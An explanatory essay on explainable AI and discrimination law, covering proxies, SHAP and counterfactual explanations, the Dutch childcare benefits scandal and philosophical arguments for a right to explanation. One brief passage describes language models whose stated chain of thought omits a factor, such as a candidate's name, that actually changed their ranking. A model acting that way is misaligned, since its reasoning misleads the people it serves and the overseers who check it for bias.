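# Explainable AI as an ethical requirement: what explanations can do about discrimination in automated decisions

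## What it means to explain an automated decision, and what counts as discrimination

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of the demand for it comes from automated decisions, which are decisions about people that a computer system makes wholly or largely without human judgement. For example, a bank's software may refuse a credit application without any employee opening the file. Employers screen job applicants this way, and officials in the US justice system use computed risk scores when they decide on bail and parole.

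Many people hold that automated decision systems ought to be explainable, and one of their main reasons is discrimination. Without knowing why the software refused an applicant, nobody can tell whether it refused her because of her race. But "explanation" and "discrimination" each cover several things, and an explanation that helps with one kind of discrimination may be useless against another.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

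Discrimination law forbids certain differences in treatment based on protected attributes, such as race, sex or disability. European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice of the EU sets out the definitions from the EU's directive on racial equality in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). Direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. For example, a landlord discriminates directly by turning a family away because they are Roma. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It does not require intent. For example, an employer discriminates indirectly by demanding a school diploma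 for warehouse work that does not need one, in a town where few members of a minority finished school. The nearest terms in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact, respectively, though the doctrines do not match exactly.

Many hard cases involve a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The best known proxy is the US ZIP code, which is a good guide to race in highly segregated areas (Huang and Grote 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). A lender therefore cannot make its software fair just by deleting the race column. Computer scientists call that approach "fairness through unawareness". Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that it fails because the remaining inputs still encode the deleted one, so a model trained on past decisions can go on treating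 the groups differently.

The *CHEZ* case shows how a rule can discriminate through a proxy, even when no computer is involved. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company had fixed the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. Elsewhere it put them at 1.70 metres, where customers could read them. The company said this was because of tampering and illegal connections. Its rule applied to every customer in the district and mentioned no ethnic group. According to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnicity had led to it. If the company could prove that ethnicity had played no part, the practice was still unjustified indirect discrimination because it stigmatised everybody who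 lived there.

The same rule, with the same effects, could therefore be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on why the company had adopted it. Suppose the company had told Ms Nikolova that her meter was on a pylon because her shop was in Gizdova mahala. That explanation would have been accurate, but it would not have settled whether the company had discriminated directly.

A more recent case concerned a rule that came closer to naming the group outright. Denmark's law on public housing singles out "transformation areas" in which it seeks to reduce the share of public family housing. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment, one mark of such an area is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of its residents over the previous five years. According to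 the summary in the Asylum Law Database's *CJEU*, the court again answered that the law may amount to direct or indirect discrimination. Both definitions also cover automated decisions, because neither depends on whether a clerk or a computer applies the rule.

### Secrecy, complexity and expertise

A refused applicant who wants to know how a system reached its decision can face three separate obstacles, which people tend to lump together under the term "black box".

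The owner of an automated system may keep it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that a person could follow the model if the company published it, but the company keeps it as a trade secret.

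Complexity is a different problem because it remains even when a model is fully disclosed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a toy neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs: race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. Even this network had 941 adjustable weights and 40 interacting neurons. A student given all 941 weights would not understand how the network predicted their grade, and neither would most statisticians.

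Huang and Grote take up an objection from Grote's earlier work: reading an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and one cannot assume a layperson has either. A loan applicant, for example, may not understand a table of coefficients that a credit analyst reads easily.

Each obstacle needs its own remedy. A court order can end secrecy but may leave the 941 weights as hard to understand as before. An expert adviser can help a layperson read a published formula but can do little with an unpublished one.

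### A lender with two inputs

An invented lender makes it possible to compare the kinds of explanation on a case where the whole truth is known. The lender gives each applicant a score:

*score = 0.1 × annual income in thousands, minus 3 if the applicant lives in district D*

A lender approves a loan at a score of 2 or more. An applicant who earns 40 thousand gets 4 points for her income but loses 3 for living in district D, so she scores 1 and the lender refuses her. The lender never asks about race. But suppose most people in D belong to a racial minority and few people elsewhere do. The district is then a proxy for race.

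Anybody who sees the formula can work out that residents of D need an income of 50 thousand and everybody else needs 20 thousand. The formula is a readable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly. The usual technical term is "interpretable model". Rudin argues that the term cannot have an all-purpose definition, because what people can follow varies from field to field. For data in tables, a small number of conditions is often a good sign that a model is readable.

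A model simple enough to read can predict about as well as a complex one. Rudin reprints a model that an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found in criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors but has a similar error rate on the Broward County data. CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of its error rate on past cases and a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

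The first rule in this list contains the word "male", so a reader can see immediately that the model uses sex, a protected attribute. The list also uses prior offences, and Rudin notes that criminal history and age are correlated with race in all of the datasets she and her colleagues use. A reader can't discover that correlation from the three rules without data about the population. The lender's formula has the same limit. It shows the penalty for district D but not who lives there.

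### Feature attribution

Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret or uses a model too complex to read. It can still offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common type is feature attribution, which gives each input, or "feature", a share of the credit or blame for the output.

The best known methods are LIME and SHAP. With LIME, an analyst varies the inputs around one case, records the model's output for each variation, and fits a small linear formula to the results, with the closest variations counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on an idea from game theory. In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide their joint winnings when they contributed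 unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

The share of input *i* is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in that group. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general. Suppose we start out knowing nothing about the applicant and reveal her details one at a time, recording how much the average output changes when input *i* is revealed. The formula gives the mean of that change over every possible order of revealing the details. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

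Suppose that the lender's applicants have an average income of 40 thousand and that 45% of them live in D. There are only four averages to work out.

| What is known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 40 − 3 × 0.45 = 2.65 |
| She earns 40 | 0.1 × 40 − 3 × 0.45 = 2.65 |
| She lives in D | 0.1 × 40 − 3 = 1 |
| Both | 0.1 × 40 − 3 = 1 |

The two inputs can be considered in two orders, and each order counts for half. If her district comes first, the average falls from 2.65 to 1. If her income comes first, the average stays at 2.65, and her district then lowers it to 1. Either way, the district's share is −1.65 and income's is 0. Adding the shares to the average gives her score, 2.65 − 1.65 = 1. For a linear formula like this one, an input's share can be calculated more quickly by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average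 value of that input, which gives −3 × (1 − 0.45) = −1.65 for the district.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Race is not an input, so it gets no credit and does not appear in the explanation the applicant receives.

The zero for income means that she earns exactly what the average applicant earns. Income still mattered to the refusal, since with 50 thousand she would have had the loan. The district's −1.65 is also relative to the pool. If 90% of applicants lived in D, the average score would be 1.3 and the district's share would shrink to −0.3, although the rule would still take three points off her score. An attribution measures how a case differs from the average case, which matters when comparing attributions between groups.

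Defining *v* also involves a choice. The calculation above lets the unknown inputs vary over all applicants, regardless of what is known about this one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call this the interventional version in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* and describe it as widely used. Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages only over applicants who share the known details. If people in D earn less than people elsewhere, the two versions divide the credit between district and income differently, even for the same applicant and lender.

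Lundberg and Lee also proved a theorem that helps explain the appeal of SHAP. Among all methods that split an output into a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's actual output. An absent input must get nothing. If someone changes the model so that an input contributes more, that input's share must not fall. Once one has chosen *v*, these conditions determine every share. The theorem does not show whether a division of credit is what a refused applicant needs.

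### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the method for automated decisions, give the example of an applicant who was denied a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered one with £45,000. A program finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues measure this by dividing the size of the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding the results. The person who receives the explanation does not need to understand how the model works internally.

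Two counterfactuals hold for the refused applicant, each changing a single input. She would have got the loan with a score of 4 if she had lived outside D, or with a score of 2 if she had earned 50 thousand. A letter that mentions the district would reveal the district rule. If the letter mentions only income, she would have no idea that the rule exists and would reasonably conclude that she was refused for earning too little, when a neighbour across the boundary could borrow on less than half the income she needs.

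Mathematics alone can't determine which of two counterfactuals is closer. Someone has to decide, for example, how much extra income is equivalent to a move across town. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. They also pointed out that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school example, the same network scored every student, but the counterfactuals changed race for black students and not for white students.

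A lender with something to hide can exploit the choice of which counterfactual to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, work through an invented case in which a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has five valid counterfactuals. If the lender has committed itself to the one with the fewest changes, it must tell her that she would have been approved as a man earning €28,000. But if it looks at the list first, it can announce a standard measure of distance instead, which is also defensible. The closest counterfactual is then a woman of 31 with a permanent job and €26,000, by a margin of 1.025 to 1.044, and the explanation doesn't mention gender. Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an outside auditor could detect this kind of selection. They found that the ordinary variation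 among honestly chosen counterfactuals often hides it, and even full access to the procedure may not be enough to detect it.

How useful a counterfactual is depends on whether the applicant wants recourse or contestation. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. Contestation means showing that the decision was wrong or unlawful and should be reversed. Huang and Grote argue that a single counterfactual can rarely serve both purposes. Recourse requires features that a person can change, such as income or work experience, whereas the features that a decision-maker should not use, such as race or age, tend to be fixed. A complete check for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. For example, a model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, and would have accepted only as a white man. The number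 of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of suspect attributes.

The lender's district rule does not fit this scheme well. People can move house, so a lender could even pass off "had you lived outside D" as friendly advice. It gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision only if she also knows who lives in D. The counterfactual that Huang and Grote consider especially powerful, "had you been white, you would have been approved", is false here, because she would still score 1 if only her race were different.

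### What one explanation reveals about other people

Whether a decision is discriminatory in law depends on how the decision-maker treats one person compared with others. A post-hoc explanation of the kind described here concerns only one person. An applicant who learns that her district counted for −1.65 will naturally assume that the woman next door faced the same deduction, but she may not be justified in doing so.

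The applicant's inference about this lender is justified, provided she knows that its score is a plain sum of an income part and a district part. Günther and colleagues prove that without some such knowledge the inference can fail completely. They call an explanation uninformative if, for any finite set of other cases, it rules out no model behaviour that the decision itself had not already ruled out. For tabular data with numerical inputs, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals are both uninformative when the model may be a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) of any depth. Collecting any finite number of these explanations does not help. Both methods become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest one is informative even for deep trees, because every nearer case must then get the same decision as the applicant, but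 the search programs used in practice give no such guarantee.

The standard is severe because it concerns what a reader can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what she could conclude with high probability, which is how people usually reason. In practice, though, a lender that sends out attributions without disclosing what kind of model it uses gives each applicant a number about herself but no firm basis for comparing her treatment with anyone else's.

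### Causes and reasons

The discussion so far has treated a decision as the output of a calculation. If an applicant asked a human loan officer why she had rejected him, she might instead say that she believed he could not repay and that she wanted to protect the bank from a loss. This is a reason explanation, which gives the considerations for which an agent acted rather than the causes of an event. It has an intentional structure, meaning that it explains the act by the agent's beliefs and goals. In the *CHEZ* case, the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination depended on considerations of this sort.

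Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text that looks like a reason explanation. A model that ranks job applications can also give reasons for ranking one candidate higher, before or with its answer. This text is its stated reasoning, often called chain of thought. The model has an unstated bias if a factor affects its decisions but does not appear in its stated reasoning, such as a candidate's name that changes the ranking but is never mentioned.

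There are four competing views on what explanations can do about discrimination in automated decisions. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that whoever uses an automated system owes an explanation to the person it judges. Others want to find hidden bias by looking inside the model. A third group relies on outcome tests, which compare a system's decisions or errors across groups or matched applicants without examining its inner workings. Sceptics reply to all of them that a system without intentions has no reasons to give. Much of the dispute depends on four questions of fact: whether an explanation can reveal discrimination that operates through a proxy, whether people notice discrimination when they see an explanation, whether a language model's stated reasoning shows what decided the case, and whether an explanation that satisfies the law lets a person challenge the decision.

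## The view that people judged by a machine are owed an explanation

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, which also pay out childcare benefits, began using software to pick out claims that might be incorrect. They went on to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and often refused to tell them what they had supposedly done wrong. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authorities seem to have owed these parents an explanation. Philosophers who agree have still had to work out why an institution owes one, who is entitled to it and what it should contain.

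### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of day care, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance, calculates the exact amount later and reclaims any excess. Parents can claim if they live legally in the Netherlands and work or study, whether or not they are Dutch citizens.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and on parliamentary documents, describes how the software worked. The authorities developed this "risk classification model" by comparing past correct claims with incorrect ones. It had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and the total was the claim's risk score. The system approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review, during which the family's payments stopped. One of the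 factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it received higher scores.

The official reviewing a claim had no information about why it had scored so high, but could label the parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If the contract with the day-care centre lacked a signature, the authorities could reclaim everything the family had received. If a supposed fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more.

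Officials asked the parents for further evidence but often did not answer when parents asked what was missing or incorrect. The parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them, what the risk factors were or how they had scored. Without this information, Amnesty International points out, they also could not bring a claim of discrimination against the model. In 2021 Amnesty International read EU data protection law as giving people a right to information about a system's logic only when a decision was fully automated, so the right covered parents whose claims the software had approved but not those under suspicion.

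In July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced, the Data Protection Authority established that the model used applicants' nationality. The regulator also found that in May 2018 the tax authorities still held records of second nationalities for over 1.4 million people, which they should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Officials had also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

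A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no redress for the discrimination itself. The government replied that taking citizenship into account was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument because the answer to the citizenship question changed people's scores.

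The regulator fined the Dutch tax authorities €2.75 million in 2021 for discriminatory practices. It fined them another €3.7 million the following year over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports.

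A list of the risk factors would have exposed the citizenship question without SHAP or any other mathematics. But it would not have revealed that officials searched by hand for Ghanaian applicants, or made the repayment rules less harsh. Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small part of the scandal.

### An interest in standing up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) makes the best known argument for a right to such explanations. She takes her account of rights from another philosopher, T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on what people and institutions may do. These limits are burdens, so they need justifying. A limit amounts to a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

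The interest here is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People want a say in the rules that govern them. They want to be able to plan around those rules, as a student does by taking the courses a job requires. They also want to hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfair treatment. These abilities depend on one another, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if one can't get an error corrected at the end.

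Vredenburgh's argument applies only to hierarchies that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because the institution can coerce them or because it controls something they need, such as credit or work. The people at the top of these hierarchies may act for bad reasons or know too little about those below them. She argues that when an institution can seriously damage the prospects of people who cannot reasonably avoid it, it is legitimate only if they can follow its rules and challenge its mistakes.

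Opacity takes these abilities away. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals to them. Vredenburgh sees the same problem in Kafka's *The Trial*, where Josef K. never learns the charge against him. Her argument applies equally to opaque bureaucracies that don't use computers.

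One could reply that people who suspect discrimination need evidence, which can be easier to get than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled service jobs that all required a personality test. Every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the US agency that enforces employment law, although nobody had explained the rejections to either of them.

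But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have known what to do with the word "red". Some employers, for example, check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her probably does not know that it was meant to measure trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether it does. To contest the decision, she needs to know how the employer justifies using credit scores.

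This is a good argument that evidence alone is not enough for most people, but it is less clear that an explanation would be enough. Behm's advantage over other applicants was a lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh in effect concedes that people need more than an explanation by adding free expert help to the right.

### Rules, reasons and free experts

Vredenburgh asks for explanations that differ from those computer scientists usually produce. She wants decision-makers to give a normative explanation, which states the relevant rule in general terms and gives the main reasons for it. For people who want to plan ahead, she adds causal explanations, which combine the rule with facts about what tends to produce the result the institution wants. In lending, a causal explanation would describe what generally helps people repay their loans, whereas the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues describe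 what would have changed one applicant's result.

The lender with two inputs would therefore have to tell the refused applicant that living in district D takes three points off her score, and why. If the lender says that residents of D have defaulted more often in the past, she can ask whether that is true, whether it is still true, and whether the lender could have looked at her own payment record instead. A SHAP value of −1.65 for the district would not have prompted any of these questions.

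Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about how detailed an explanation should be. An explanation simple enough for a layperson may leave out what she needs to know, but she may need an expert to understand one detailed enough to be useful. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve both problems, but it would burden decision-makers, who would have to collect a great deal of data and document every step.

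She answers that institutions should provide general descriptions of their rules, and that people should have free access to experts and advocates who can help them use those descriptions. Caseworkers in welfare offices already do some of this work. When Indiana piloted an automated welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which paper or signature was missing.

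Such an adviser would be especially useful to somebody who suspects discrimination. Günther and colleagues showed that an explanation of one decision may not establish with certainty how the same system treats anybody else. But an adviser who hears from hundreds of refused applicants can notice that most of them live in D and find out who lives there. Vredenburgh points out that US employment law also relies on patterns, because the motive for a single rejection is rarely clear. Under the federal agency's rule of thumb, it is evidence of discrimination if a protected group's hiring rate falls below about 80% of the most successful group's. The employer then has to justify its procedure.

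The duty is stricter when more is at stake. Vredenburgh thinks an institution that imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements may not use a procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply. The Dutch model would presumably fail this test. For benefits such as jobs, where a single refusal usually matters less, more abstract explanations are enough, and an employer may owe a justification only once there is evidence of unfairness. A rejected applicant who only suspects unfairness might then have to wait until enough people like her have complained. Vredenburgh also warns that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision if there is no appeals process.

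### An explanation owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, starts from the power of institutions rather than the interests of the people they judge. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He considers all such power suspect at first because it puts people at risk of wrongful interference, places some above others and takes decisions about a society away from its members.

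The suspicion remains even when the results are good. Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it, and he thinks governing power needs a satisfactory answer to all three questions. A wise and kind dictator may use power for good ends, but that does not settle how it should be used or who should use it. To exercise power legitimately, rulers must follow known rules, treat like cases alike and answer for what they do. To have authority, they need authorisation from the people they rule.

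Lazar next argues for what he calls the publicity requirement, that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether these conditions hold. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of the draw. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The constable was properly chosen but can't prove it, so Lazar argues that the town has failed to confer authority and the order gives the passer-by no reason to obey. Similarly, he argues that people who cannot tell whether their rulers treat them as equals do not live on equal terms with them.

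If this is right, an institution that governs by computer owes an explanation of its decisions primarily to the political community. It must be able to give one when the community or its representatives ask, but it does not have to write to every refused applicant. An explanation of the system as a whole will often be enough.

Lazar also describes what the public needs to know, and little of it concerns the inner workings of a neural network:

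- which rules the system applies, and whether somebody altered them to suit the software;
- what data it relies on, and whether they are appropriate evidence for this kind of decision;
- whether it treats like cases alike, which one can partly check by changing an applicant's race and leaving everything else as it was;
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally good model, would have given a different answer;
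- which people made the choices behind it, and who authorised them.

The check on race has limits, as Lazar acknowledges. It can miss proxies for race, and race is so bound up with the rest of a person's life that varying it alone may make no sense.

Lazar and Vredenburgh both discuss an Australian system, known as Robodebt, that sent welfare recipients notices demanding repayment of supposed overpayments. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in periods when they had little or no income. Vredenburgh uses the case to illustrate how knowing a general rule can help individuals, who were able to correct their debts once campaigners had publicised the method. Lazar stresses that the government had no right to apply the rule at all, which gave everyone in Australia grounds for complaint, including people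 who never received a notice.

The difference matters to people who suspect discrimination. Vredenburgh gives them their own claim against the institution, while Lazar gives them allies, such as regulators, members of parliament and journalists, who can demand to see the whole system and compare how it treats different groups. Discrimination often shows up only in such comparisons, so Lazar's kind of explanation seems better suited to finding it. In the Dutch case, the regulator established the use of nationality. But by then the authorities had been using the model for seven years, and a family facing a demand for tens of thousands of euros needs to know sooner. The two duties are compatible, and Lazar describes Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his.

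His version answers the worry that people will game a system once they know how it works better than Vredenburgh's does. An institution can explain a fraud model to elected representatives in private, but not to the claimants. Vredenburgh's response is to tell people what really causes good outcomes, so that their efforts to score well also make them better borrowers or employees. This works better for lending than for fraud detection.

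### What the right would be a right to

Laws on automated decisions often refer vaguely to "meaningful information". Elanor Taylor, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, observes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that this is too broad to be much use, since the fact that an opaque system made the decision is itself meaningful information. She instead asks what people want explanations for and uses that to work out what an explanation must contain. The purposes she lists are transparency itself, checking decisions for fairness, protecting one's autonomy and judging whether a system harms society more widely.

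An explanation that serves these purposes has to identify a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. It also has to describe that factor at the right level of detail, which depends on who is asking. Taylor imagines a mortgage applicant whose bank tells her that she was refused for lack of a long-term loan history. If she wants to know what to do before applying again, that is a good explanation. If she wants to know whether the bank is fair, she has to ask why loan history counts. Loan history would be the difference maker whether it counts because it is a sign that somebody uses credit responsibly or merely because it goes with being rich, but in the second case the bank is arguably entrenching inequality.

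People sometimes need a reason explanation of why a factor counts. Taylor thinks this need poses a serious problem for a right to explanation. This is one of her three objections.

She first raises the technical doubt that it may be impossible to reliably identify the difference makers in a complex system. This seems too pessimistic for a single decision, because a counterfactual explanation identifies a difference maker even when nobody understands the model. The doubt is stronger when the aim is to check a system for fairness, which requires comparing people.

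Taylor's objection about reasons is that software may not have any. People can instead ask the organisation that uses the software, and Taylor accepts that a system's decisions may reflect its owner's reasons. But owners often don't disclose their reasons. In the Dutch case, Amnesty International had to infer from the citizenship question that somebody had assumed foreigners were more likely to cheat.

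Vredenburgh avoids part of this problem because her normative explanations concern the reasons in favour of a rule, whatever anyone's motives were. She argues that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing its motives. This works well for indirect discrimination, which depends on whether the rule is justified, but less well for direct discrimination, because a company can state a respectable reason, such as the tampering in the *CHEZ* case, for a rule it adopted for another reason.

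Taylor's remaining objection is that the right would be radical. Society never demanded this much information from bank managers or actuaries, and providing it would mean overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else. She sees this as a reason to expect a very strong case for the right, not as a refutation. Vredenburgh replies to the general worry about burden by pointing to existing duties. British employers are expected to have clear rules of conduct and to record their reasons for disciplining staff, and US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. These examples show that some explanation is feasible, but not that a lender could feasibly explain why each factor in a complex model counts, which is what Taylor's mortgage applicant wants to know. Taylor recommends that people judge automated systems by their outcomes instead.

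### When explanation costs accuracy

Another objection is that people's interest in self-advocacy, though real, cannot support a general right to an explanation. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it reliably tracks the truth and others can check it independently. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. The conflict arises for human decision-makers, and a similar one arises in AI systems. They conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions systematically worse.

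Requiring a checkable explanation may make some decisions worse, such as the choice of a research director. A committee may recognise the best candidate through qualities that nobody thought to put in the advertisement. If it has to justify its choice by criteria that an outsider can check, it may fall back on counting publications and choose somebody worse. If it instead chooses freely and cites the publication count afterwards, outsiders can check the count, but the explanation is false.

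This raises a difficulty for Vredenburgh's proposal that an institution can decide with a complex model and explain itself with simpler rules. The simpler rules will sometimes be wrong about the case at hand, and she acknowledges that they may give people an illusion of understanding. She responds by forbidding opaque procedures in some high-stakes cases, where she has to accept any loss of accuracy, and tolerating rougher explanations in others.

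How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on the task. The three-rule list that Rudin reprints had about the same error rate as COMPAS on the Florida data, so a readable model does not always predict worse. Lazar adds that accuracy is sometimes impossible to establish. Doctors can test an unexplained treatment in a controlled trial, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk score, nobody can learn what that defendant would have done if released.

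The objection also applies to fewer decisions than it might seem to. The law sets the conditions for a childcare benefit, so when the Dutch authorities told a family that its claim was invalid, they could have named the missing signature without any loss of accuracy. The model had to discover criteria only for choosing which families to investigate. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that institutions owe full explanations in some cases on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Somebody who suspects discrimination can appeal directly to legality and fairness, so she may not need a right based on self-advocacy. But she loses the general entitlement that would have let her ask for an explanation before she had any particular suspicion.

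Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. They argue against both a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and versions of the right that rest on public reason, the idea that political power must be justifiable to those subject to it. Their position is compatible with the view that opaque systems are wrong for some other reason.

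### What decision-makers owe before anybody asks

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans or parole, have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic and concern what the decision-maker knows and believes, while others are practical and concern how she acts on it. Relying on an automated system can violate these duties, and when it does, that is a weighty reason against using an opaque system. Grant and colleagues do not claim that this always happens.

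On this view, the wrong occurs earlier than it does under a right to explanation. Suppose a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail because of a score that none of its members can interpret, and the prisoner never asks why. Nobody has refused him an explanation, but he could still complain that the board did not properly consider his case. If the score was high partly because of where he grew up, the members had no way to notice that and would not have known to ask whether it should count against him.

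The Dutch officials who reviewed the flagged claims had no explanation either. They were supposed to provide human judgement, but they saw a family's high score without learning that citizenship had contributed to it. A letter explaining the score would have helped the parents object. An official with the same information could have discounted the score before accusing anybody, if she recognised the problem and had the authority to act on it.

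## The view that hidden bias is found by looking inside the model

An official can discount a factor such as citizenship only if somebody has found out that the system uses it. Many computer scientists see finding such factors as the main purpose of explanations. A developer or auditor looks inside the model, finds out which factors it relies on and removes any it should not use. The person judged need not receive an explanation, so the approach does not depend on whether institutions owe her one.

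Supporters of this view disagree about which models to use. Some choose whichever model predicts best, however complex, and then explain it with post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. Others want readable models for all high-stakes decisions, so that nobody needs a post-hoc explanation. The best-known advocate of readable models is Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

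The best-known success of post-hoc explanation comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

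They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same photos with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that had counted towards the answer. After seeing these, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

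This was a small experiment, and no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. It was also an easy case, because people know that snow is not part of a wolf, whereas a proxy such as the lender's district D is harder to recognise.

Another experiment in the paper shows why one might look inside a model that has already passed its tests. A classifier sorted posts from online newsgroups into Christianity and atheism, and got 94% of new posts right. The posts contained giveaways such as header lines and authors' names, however, and on ordinary web pages about religion the classifier got only 57.3% right, little better than chance. A version trained without many of these giveaways did worse on the posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69%. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier.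 Laypeople recruited online, who saw explanations of both classifiers' answers, were good at identifying the one that worked better on web pages.

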